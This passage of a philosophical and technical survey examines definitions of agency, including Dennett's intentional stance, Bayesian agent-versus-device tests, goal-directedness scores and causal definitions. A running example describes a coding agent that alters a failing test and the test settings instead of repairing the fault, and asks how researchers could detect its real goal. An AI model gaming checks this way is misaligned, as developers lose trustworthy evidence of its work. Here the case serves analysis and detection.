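Several philosophers have given up on a single line between agents and non-agents. Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions of agency, which Fourie lists as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. By intentionality Dung means acting for reasons, so the property central to the standard account becomes one dimension of five. Each system then has a profile across these dimensions. A bacterium maintains itself but plans nothing, while a coding agent can plan and has wide effects but depends on a developer to start it. The question of which has more agency may have no answer unless we specify which dimensions matter.

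Sebo instead divides agency into minimal, intentional and rational levels, each of which includes the one below. He thinks that minimal agency, which also requires adapting to an environment with some independence, may fit a wide range of living things, and he connects the two upper levels more closely with moral status and responsibility. According to Facal, he therefore advised people to ask which capacities matter for the problem at hand, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. For example, a safety engineer might need to know only that a coding agent persists when something blocks it, which is a matter of minimal agency.

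Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, also reject a single threshold for agency, because they think it gets in the way of practical ethics. They consider AI companions and software that attends meetings for its user. Such systems respond to social norms and change how people treat one another, which Symons and Abumusab count as a form of social agency, though unlike a human adult's. Showing only that a companion program isn't a full agent would leave these effects unaddressed.

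Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reply that a threshold is still useful because people rely on machines but trust agents. Under their threshold, an agent's actions must always depend on its environment, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and must in turn change all three. An agent need not be alive or conscious. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables qualifies, but a single-celled organism doesn't, because they think its reactions depend on what kind of organism it is and not on its own past. They judged that language models in 2024 were not yet agents, but suggested that combining an architecture in which simulated characters keep memories with tools for doing real experiments might produce one.

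A property that comes in degrees can still have a threshold. Baldness does, for example, when an insurance company decides how much hair loss it will pay for. But a threshold has to suit a purpose, and the graded accounts are right that trusting a colleague, regulating a product and explaining an animal's behaviour may each need a different one. Their weakness is that they don't explain how to use the profile they produce. A person who must decide whether to hold somebody responsible for the altered test will need a threshold.

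### Agency as a social matter

All of these accounts look for agency in the system itself. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) think this is a mistake that AI research has made for decades. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a relation that emerges from social interactions in which people hold someone accountable. Whether something has agency can change with the observer and with the technical or legal setting. On this view, testing a coding agent in isolation could not reveal its agency, just as a chemical test of a banknote could not reveal that shops accept it.

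Timaite and Castelle also suggest that companies might want the public to see AI models as agents because blame can then shift from the company that built the model to an opaque neural network. Saying "the agent altered the test" does make it easy to forget who gave the agent permission to edit the file.

The sociological account fits accountability well. People do decide together who must answer for what, and the same program could be a tool in one office and something closer to a colleague in another. But the account doesn't fit Frankfurt's spider, because nobody holds a spider to account, and the difference between walking and having its legs pulled existed before anyone described it. The account is therefore better as a theory of how people assign responsibility than as a replacement for every other sense of agency. The warning about blame holds whether or not a coding agent has some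 agency of its own.

### Verdicts on the four examples

The accounts disagree most sharply about the bacterium and the coding agent. Philosophers who begin from self-maintenance accept the bacterium as an agent and reject the coding agent, while those who begin from representation or individual learning tend to accept the coding agent and reject the bacterium. Barandiaran and Almendros state the verdicts on bacteria and language models that the table gives for them, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil state theirs on single-celled organisms and language models. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions. The table has no row for Timaite and Castelle because they think whether something is an agent depends on the social setting. A dash means that the account doesn't address the case.

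| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Go network | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: guidance | Purposive, but perhaps only a mechanism | Probably | Purposive within the game, but perhaps only a mechanism | Purposive, but perhaps only a mechanism |
| Barandiaran and Almendros: biological conditions | No | Yes | No | No, but partly meets interactional asymmetry |
| Cossette-Lefebvre: self-directed ends | No | Probably | No | No |
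| Floridi and Sanders: three criteria | No, only interactive | Probably | No, once training has ended | Probably |
| Butlin: reinforcement learning | – | – | Minimal agency, but not acting for reasons | Unclear whether it acts for reasons |
| List and Pettit: representation and motivation | Borderline | Doubtful | Borderline | Probably |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil: individual history | No | No | No | Not yet, judging by models of 2024 |
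| Dung: five dimensions | Very low on all | Goal-directed, but no planning | Skilled, but with very narrow effects | Higher on planning and efficacy; reasons disputed |
| Sebo: three levels | Borderline minimal | Minimal | Minimal at most | Minimal; intentional level disputed |

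## When treating a system as an agent predicts it best

On most of the accounts so far, an agent must have some particular feature, such as a metabolism, a history of its own, or states that represent the world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from prediction instead. Someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its reply by asking which move would help it win, without working out what its circuits will do. Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if this way of predicting it works well enough.

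Researchers have since given his idea a mathematical form, which lets them calculate how much better they can predict a system by treating it as an agent than by treating it as a device. But the result depends on which goals they consider, because any behaviour is optimal for some goal.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett proposed the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His best-known account of it, *True Believers* (1981), describes three strategies for predicting what something will do.

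An observer taking the **physical stance** works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a simple way when she predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. An observer taking the **design stance** ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, this assumption fails and the observer has to go back to physics.

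An observer who takes the **intentional stance** treats a system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. She predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if its beliefs were true. In Dennett's example, she predicts that a chess computer will not take a knight because it knows that this would lead to losing a rook, and it doesn't want that.

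The strategy works on people almost all the time, and on most other mammals. Dennett also applies it to clams, to thermostats, and to apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician who was explaining how to protect a water pump once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but is sometimes tricked into taking a second-best path.

These last examples suggest that the strategy works too easily. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a further condition, which he calls unity. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations. A physiologist would probably find nothing common to all these movements that the animal's other movements lack, so "it is looking for food" picks out a unity that the physical description misses. A thermostat makes one kind of response to one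 kind of measurement, so saying that it wants the room to be at 65 degrees doesn't unite anything that its wiring diagram leaves separate.

A coding agent could meet Bennett's condition more easily. It might try to repair the fault, then edit the test, then change the settings that determine which tests run. These steps have little in common as edits to files, but they all make sense if the agent is trying to get a passing result.

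### Why there may be no further fact

Dennett argues that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He thinks belief is objective, but that an observer can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and can confirm it only by seeing how well the predictions turn out. His position differs from two common views. One treats having a belief like having a virus, as an internal matter of fact about which outsiders can only make good guesses. The other treats it like having style, so whether a system has a belief depends on one's interests.

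He defends the objective part with a story about Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Earth but miss a real pattern in what people do. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A person who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A Martian can make the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and would have to start again if a road were closed, whereas the person would still expect the car to arrive by another route.

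In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett compared beliefs to the shapes in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One group of five cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid. Someone who follows the glider can predict what will happen with far less information than someone who lists the state of every cell. The glider is a real pattern, but nothing beyond the cells makes it a glider.

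If beliefs are patterns of this kind, some questions about what a system believes may have no answer. Suppose two interpretations ascribe different beliefs and desires to a system but predict its behaviour equally well. On Dennett's view, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. He thought such ties were very unlikely for a creature as complicated as a human.

Cases where two interpretations predict behaviour equally well may be more common with AI systems. For example, "it wants the test to pass" and "it wants the developer's approval" predict the same behaviour from a coding agent as long as the developer looks only at the test result. If the two interpretations would predict the same behaviour in all circumstances, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which one is correct.

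*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises the intentional stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. This goes further than *True Believers*, in which an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance but not whether it will succeed.

### Agents and devices

If predictive success is what matters, it should be measurable. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone, by comparing two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives the system's outputs directly from its inputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it nearly optimally.

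The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, so she takes a weighted average over many of each. For a series of inputs x and outputs y, the two averages are:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

In the first line, d(y | x) is the probability that device d would have produced those outputs, and w_d is the weight the observer gave d beforehand. In the second, π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u would have produced them, and w_u is the weight of that goal. Each set of weights sums to 1, so an observer who considers many rules can't give much weight to any one of them.

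Before seeing anything, the observer thinks "agent" and "device" equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | x, y) = ½M_g / (½M_g + ½M_d) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The equal priors cancel, and the odds in favour of "agent" are simply M_g divided by M_d.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right. Treated as a device, it reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. The device average can be calculated without trying them one by one. If the triangle has met a situation n times and made the same move each time, the average gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) next time. This probability starts at 1/4, a pure guess, and rises to 2/5, then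 3/6, approaching 1 as n grows.

Treated as an agent, the triangle has one of four goals, one for each balloon. At each step it makes a best move toward its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a balloon is ten steps away, there is only one best move at each step, and the triangle makes all ten. The probability of this path is 1/11 if that balloon is the goal. The path is much less likely under the other three goals, so averaging over all four gives about 1/44. Guessing each move at random would give the path a probability of less than one in a million.

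### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues report each result as a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the triangle's moves under a given description. A lower number means a better prediction. The odds between two descriptions equal *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the difference between their numbers.

When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the negative log likelihood is 18.01 as a device and 37.48 as an agent. The difference is 19.47, so the odds favor "device" by roughly *e*¹⁹·⁴⁷, or 290 million, to 1. If the circle goes round four open cells, the triangle meets only four situations, six or seven times each, and the formula above gives 18.1, close to the device figure. No goal explains the circles, because the triangle keeps moving away from any balloon it has just approached. The agent description predicts the moves less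 well than random guessing, which would score 25 × ln 4 = 34.7.

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the figures are 18.16 as a device and 11.31 as an agent. The difference of 6.85 now favours "agent", with odds of *e*⁶·⁸⁵, or about 944 to 1. That is a probability of about 99.9% that the triangle is an agent. A device with a few simple rules about when to turn would take the same path, but those rules have to be learned from the path, whereas the agent description needs only the balloon as a goal.

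| Trajectory | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.49 | 92.14 with one fixed goal; 30.30 if goals can change | Depends on the agents considered |
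| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The method considers only two descriptions, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and a high probability for one may mean only that the other is worse. For the random walk, the odds are about 12 to 1 for "device", a probability of 92%, yet neither description fits. Giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than both.

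The triangle that switches goals raises a different difficulty, because its classification depends on the observer's idea of an agent. Its path counts as the work of a device if agents can have only one goal, but the same path is clearly an agent's if they can switch goals now and then. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

They also discuss three familiar systems informally. A falling stone could be said to "want" to reach the ground, but that wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola, as Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance strongly suits the network inside DeepMind's AlphaGo, used without any search, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while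 "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

The Go network counts as an agent here, although it never looks ahead. That makes sense if the question is how best to predict the network, but it doesn't show that the network intends to win. The description is short partly because it doesn't have to repeat the rules of Go, which the observer already knows.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

The triangle's beliefs play almost no part in this test, which looks only at its moves. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision process in which the system can't see the state of the world and has to infer it from signals. Biehl and Virgo ask whether an observer can consistently read the system's internal states as beliefs about such a hidden world. There are two requirements:

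1. Each internal state stands for a set of probabilities. When a signal arrives and the internal state changes, the new probabilities must be exactly those that Bayes' rule gives.
2. The system's action must always be the best one for some goal, given those probabilities.

One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a single number m between 0 and 1. If m is at least 0.1188, the machine performs action 2. If it then receives signal 1, it replaces m with 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), so 0.5 becomes 0.648. The rule has no terms for beliefs or probabilities.

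Now imagine a world that is always in one of two conditions, A or B, and read m as the probability of A. In this world, action 2 leaves A as it is half the time and turns B into A 40% of the time. If A and B were equally likely before, A now has a probability of 0.45. Signal 1 appears 90% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A after signal 1 is:

(0.9 × 0.45) / (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

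The machine's odd-looking formula does exactly what a perfect reasoner about A and B would. The machine switches from one action to the other at 0.1188, a value from Edward Sondik's 1978 solution to this decision problem. Biehl and Virgo therefore count the machine together with this interpretation as an agent.

This test differs from Dennett's because it depends on whether an interpretation is consistent, not on whether it helps anyone predict. An observer who already knows how every internal state changes needs no further predictions. A system can also have false beliefs under this test, since A and B don't have to exist. A machine could reason perfectly about a world nothing like its surroundings, and its actions would be best only in that imagined world.

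The conditions are too strict for most real systems, because updates must follow Bayes' rule exactly. Animals and people don't do this, and a language model almost certainly doesn't either. Biehl and Virgo chose these conditions for precision and don't claim that all agents are rational. Despite this strictness, a system that has one consistent interpretation usually has others, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) points out. Anyone who thinks a real belief must be about one thing and not another needs a way to pick the correct interpretation, and the mathematics doesn't provide one.

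### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) goes back to judging systems by their behaviour, but gives each system a score instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score measures how much better an observer can predict the system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it 80% of the time. To turn "the mouse wants cheese" into a prediction, the observer needs to know how good the mouse is at getting it. The model therefore has an adjustable number β for competence. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, so the predicted probability of going toward the cheese is:

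P(toward) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

With β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it reaches the cheese. Apart from its level of success, the model assumes as little as possible about what the mouse does. Here the best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing:

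(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. This scoring avoids the problem with the random walk, where one description could be chosen only because the other was worse. Multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change the score, and the score is always zero for goals the system cannot affect.

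A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either, though they note that it would be easy to give such scores a minus sign. A thermostat would also get the maximum score of 0.69 for every decision, because its two rules were the only optimal policy in the decision process described earlier. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts the system's behavior well, but it doesn't show that the system represents the goal, let alone that it has an intention.

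MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small simulated world in which a system has to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it off a cliff. As they made the system's moves more random, it got worse at the task and its score fell toward zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for that goal also fell, even though the system still played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system is aiming at anything. When they instead scored the system on whichever goal best fit its behavior, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming at those.

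They also proved that the measure can't always separate means from ends. If a system can affect an end only through a particular means, it will score at least as high for pursuing the means as for pursuing the end. For example, a coding agent that aims at the developer's approval, and can influence it only through the test result, will score at least as high for "make the test pass" as for "please the developer". As with Dennett's tied interpretations, the two goals could be told apart only if something changed the connection between them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how a system responds to such interventions might reveal its true goals, but they leave this to later work.

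### Any behaviour fits some goal

All of these methods assume that we learn something about a system when a goal fits its behaviour. The main objection is that some goal fits every system perfectly. The simplest proof is a reward function that gives zero for everything. Every policy then earns zero, so every policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted this in 2000, when they set out the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

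The zero reward fits every behaviour equally well, so arguably it doesn't explain the system's behaviour. A second construction avoids this problem. It takes any deterministic system, meaning one that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and defines success as doing exactly what that system does. Any deviation permanently rules out success, so the system's behaviour is the only behaviour that is sure to succeed. McGregor and colleagues use this idea to prove that every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some problem. Systems that behave randomly can't be unique solutions, because random behaviour is a mixture of several fixed ways of behaving, each of which would have to do just as well.

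So even a brick's behaviour is optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to methods, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, that try to tell from behaviour whether something is an agent. But they doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real system by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does.

Dennett had anticipated the difficulty in his lecture. He said that a lectern might believe it is standing at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there, but that assuming this doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do. The same objection applies to the tailor-made goals in the proof. An observer must know everything the system will do before writing down its goal, so the goal can't help the observer predict anything new.

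Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in 2018 about coherence arguments. A person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with. Theorems in decision theory prove that anyone whose preferences avoid this and similar inconsistencies can be represented as maximising expected utility, a numerical measure of how good outcomes are. Some people concluded that a very capable AI system must pursue goals in the world, because it wouldn't waste resources on such swaps.

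Shah replied that a robot which does nothing but twitch also maximises utility, if we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the universe in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Its behaviour is consistent with that preference, yet nobody would say that it has a goal in the ordinary sense. The argument shows that consistency isn't enough to prove that advanced AI systems will have goals, though they still might. A proof would also have to assume something about their preferences.

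### Restricting the goals

The obvious remedy is to allow only some goals. Orseau and colleagues allowed four, one for each balloon, so a triangle that runs in circles can't count as an agent whose goal is to run in circles. MacDermott and colleagues let researchers limit the measurement to goals about the state of the world, leaving out the system's own actions. They warn that without such a limit, researchers would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes, because any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. But if researchers leave out what the system is really aiming at, the score will be misleadingly low.

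Xu and Rivera prefer sparse goals, which reward only a few states or transitions and give almost nothing for the rest. They compare how likely two methods are to produce a given policy. The first picks a sparse goal at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. The second is a less goal-directed method, such as picking policies at random. Sparse goals tend to require foresight, since the reward may be many steps away. However, some legitimate goals aren't sparse. A person on a country walk may enjoy every step without having a destination.

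A more general remedy is to allow every goal but give more weight to simple ones. In one version, which Orseau and colleagues describe, a goal that takes ℓ bits to write down as a computer program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Suppose the triangle makes 100 haphazard moves. Each move takes two bits to specify, so the tailor-made goal "make exactly these moves" takes about 200 bits and gets a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰. If "reach the blue balloon" takes 20 bits, it starts with about 2¹⁸⁰ times as much weight.

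This reply works well when both the behaviour and the goal proposed to explain it are complicated, but less well when the behaviour is simple. The goal "stay where you are" fits the lectern perfectly and is about as short as the device description, "never move". A preference for simplicity therefore makes the lectern a borderline case, like the thermostat, although hardly anyone thinks the lectern is one.

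A planning program that works out the best moves toward a given goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device by including the planner in the description. This means the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of the planner, however long the observer watches. That length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, it would be tiny, and the difference between agents and devices would nearly vanish.

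Orseau and colleagues consider a different weighting, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Planning is slow, so devices that contain a planner are penalised heavily. Agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time their planning takes, so everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals twice as heavily, with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). They don't derive this factor from any principle. The correction is sensible if the aim is to match people's judgements, but a verdict that depends on it can't be used to check whether those judgements are right.

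The methods can still be useful despite this objection. A researcher who wants to know whether a coding agent aims to pass tests or to repair faults can compare those two goals without ruling out a third goal of producing the agent's exact keystrokes. The objection mainly weakens the broader claim that behaviour alone can distinguish agents from everything else.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that behaviour would be insufficient even if it fitted only one interpretation. He imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed the finite number of sensible conversations that could fit into that time. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins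 with all three lines and prints the fourth.

The machine's answers are as good as the programmers could make them, but Block said that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence in its conversation belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. The same argument applies to agency. A table of Go moves filled in by a master would play exactly as the master would, so any method that examines only the moves would score them the same.

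The usual reply is that the table, like Russell and Norvig's table for chess, would be far too big to exist. Block accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because he was arguing about what intelligence is, and a merely possible machine is enough to refute a definition. The reply works better as a point about evidence. Since no real system can store an answer to everything, one that behaves sensibly in a huge variety of new situations must be using a method that needs less storage. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence of some useful internal organisation, though not that this organisation includes intentions.

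Functionalists can agree with Block, since on their view the table's internal states have the wrong relations to one another. But the right relations are hard to specify. Suppose the table's answers were the best possible for some goal. Its only internal state is its place in the table, which records every signal so far. An observer could map each record to the probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign after those signals. These probabilities would change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so the table would pass Biehl and Virgo's test until its entries ran out. To exclude the table, a theory of agency would need a condition on how a system reaches its actions, as well as the condition that someone can read its states as beliefs.

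## Defining agents by how they respond to change

If a master filled in a table of Go moves, the table would play as well as the master as long as the rules stayed the same. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, only the master would play differently. Several researchers have therefore tried to define agents by how they would respond to change. Observation alone isn't enough to apply such a definition, because someone has to make the change or know enough about the system to predict its response.

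### Reaching the same result from many starting points

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction. It must also keep doing so after a disturbance.

One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. If someone overwrites the guess with another positive number halfway through, the program carries on from there and reaches the same answer. Similarly, builders working on a house will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. By contrast, if someone moves a billiard ball while the balls are bouncing around, they will probably come to rest in a different arrangement.

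Flint treats the builders, the materials and the site as one system, because he thinks the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer. For example, a tree can grow back after someone cuts through its trunk, but no single part controls the growth. He leaves open whether optimisation requires intention.

A ball in a valley is a hard case because it fits the definition well, yet hardly anyone would say it is trying to reach the bottom. It rolls there from anywhere in the valley, and if somebody moves it, it rolls back. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions include any system that settles into a stable state, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive.

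Flint accepts that the ball and valley form an optimising system, but only a weak one. A barrier halfway down would stop the ball, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Changing a few bits of the robot's memory could also make it carry the ball to the top instead, but no change that small would make the ball roll somewhere new on its own. Flint suggests that systems that can take on a new target in this way may be close to what people mean by agents. However, a thermostat also takes on a new target when someone turns its dial.

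In a review published with Flint's essay, the reviewer objects that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If learning doesn't matter, bacteria and runaway global warming optimise in the same sense as a dangerous AI system, though they need very different solutions.

### A causal definition

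Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if somebody widened the pipe.

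The ball in the valley fails this test too. Suppose a machine at the bottom throws anything it catches back to the top. The ball will roll into the machine every time, whereas a robot with the goal of keeping the ball low could learn to stop it just before the machine.

Kenton and colleagues say that their definition avoids two problems with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. That method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it might classify something as an agent because its behaviour is optimal by accident. It also gives little basis for telling agents from devices when a system makes just one choice between two options, because any description of that behaviour is already very short.

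### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in Kenton and colleagues is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

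If it chooses left, the chance is only 0.30.

Three variables describe a single round: the direction the mouse chooses (D), where it ends up (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables. Each has a matching mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule. The mechanism for X is p, the grip of the floor, and the mechanism for U is q, which describes where the cheese tends to be.

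A researcher can intervene on either kind of variable. If she picks up the mouse in one round and puts it in the left square, she changes X but gives the mouse no reason to behave differently next time. If she moves the cheese to the left in most rounds, so that q = 0.1, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse has a chance to learn about it. Choosing left now succeeds 70% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese will change its rule. It will also switch to the left if q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slide in the opposite direction to the one it chooses.

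These experiments show that the mouse's rule depends on both the floor and the cheese, but not which of them the mouse cares about. To find out, the researcher can break the link between position and cheese, for instance by giving the mouse cheese at random, wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the floor, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so there is no later link to break. Kenton and colleagues therefore label the cheese the mouse's utility, meaning what it wants for its own sake.

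The researcher also has to check that D is a decision. To do so, she can move the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses. If the mouse's rule then stops responding to where the cheese tends to be, the rule had been responding because of what the mouse's choice would bring about. A screen that displays an arrow toward the side where the cheese has most often been isn't making a decision, because its arrow would keep changing with the cheese even if nobody followed it.

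This could help with a problem from the previous section, where a coding agent's behaviour fitted the goal "make the test pass" at least as well as "please the developer". A researcher could make the developer's approval depend on something other than the test and see whether the agent still altered the test. If it stopped, it had probably been making the test pass only to get approval.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and utilities, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, whereas habit might keep a real mouse going right. They must also never switch between equally good rules without a reason. The researcher must be able to set each mechanism freely and make the agents aware of it. The procedure also fails when two agents want the same thing. In one example, it treats a human and a robot that share a utility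 as a single agent.

### Rewiring the thermostat

Suppose an electrician replaces a heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat as it was. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on. The room gets colder still, so the thermostat leaves it on. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt when the effect of its action changes, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

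However, Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent by their definition. Similarly, they say that a trained reinforcement learning policy usually stays fixed, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the new environment would produce a different policy. The system that includes the training process is therefore an agent, while the trained policy generally isn't. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

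The insight helps explain where a system's apparent goals came from, but reveals little about the finished system. A plumber who picks a rock to block a pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe. The rock and the plumber together pass the test, but only because the plumber does. Likewise, the thermostat's engineers do all the adapting.

A coding agent's language model also stays fixed while it works, but the agent can read. If a developer tells it that a reviewer will now inspect the code and ignore the test result, it might repair the fault instead of altering the test. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because anyone can tell them about a change in ordinary language, and the same is true of a coding agent. If the agent responds appropriately to a wide range of such changes, it has adapted without being retrained, which neither the thermostat nor the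 Go network can do.

Whether this counts as a change of policy is open to dispute. The message changes the text the model receives, but not its rule for turning text into actions. Ryan Carey raised a similar difficulty in a comment on *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post in which the paper's lead author, zac_kenton, introduced it. Carey wrote that applying the definition to a physical system requires first deciding what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of an action's effects. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

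Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a reflex results from a decision by evolution, because humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world. He would like a theory of "proper agents", whose agency is their own and not just inherited from evolution, design or training. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He thought an ant probably didn't quite qualify, and a bacterium seems even less likely to. The causal definition could therefore rank a coding agent above a bacterium, which reverses their order under the three biological conditions.

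### What an adaptable agent must know

An agent that copes with many changes presumably has to know something about how its environment works. People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that every good controller must have a model of what it controls. But Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it proves much less: there is an optimal controller whose behaviour is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. They offer a stronger theorem, which concerns an agent's regret:

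regret = (expected utility of the best policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy)

The theorem applies to an agent whose regret stays low when its environment changes in many different ways. Someone who knows the agent's policy after each change can work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility, including things the agent can't observe. The model is exact if the agent's regret is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

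The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Predicting tomorrow's weather fits this assumption, while steering a car doesn't.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent copes with changes to any variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of changes. It also knows which change has happened.
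- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable has effects but never makes a difference to the best decision.

A simple example shows how choices can reveal a model. An agent decides whether to take an umbrella. It gets 1 point for having the umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 points otherwise. A researcher wants to find out what chance of rain, r, the agent's policy implies. She tells the agent that with probability m she will make it rain for certain, and that otherwise the weather will take its course. The overall chance of rain is then:

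m + (1 − m)r

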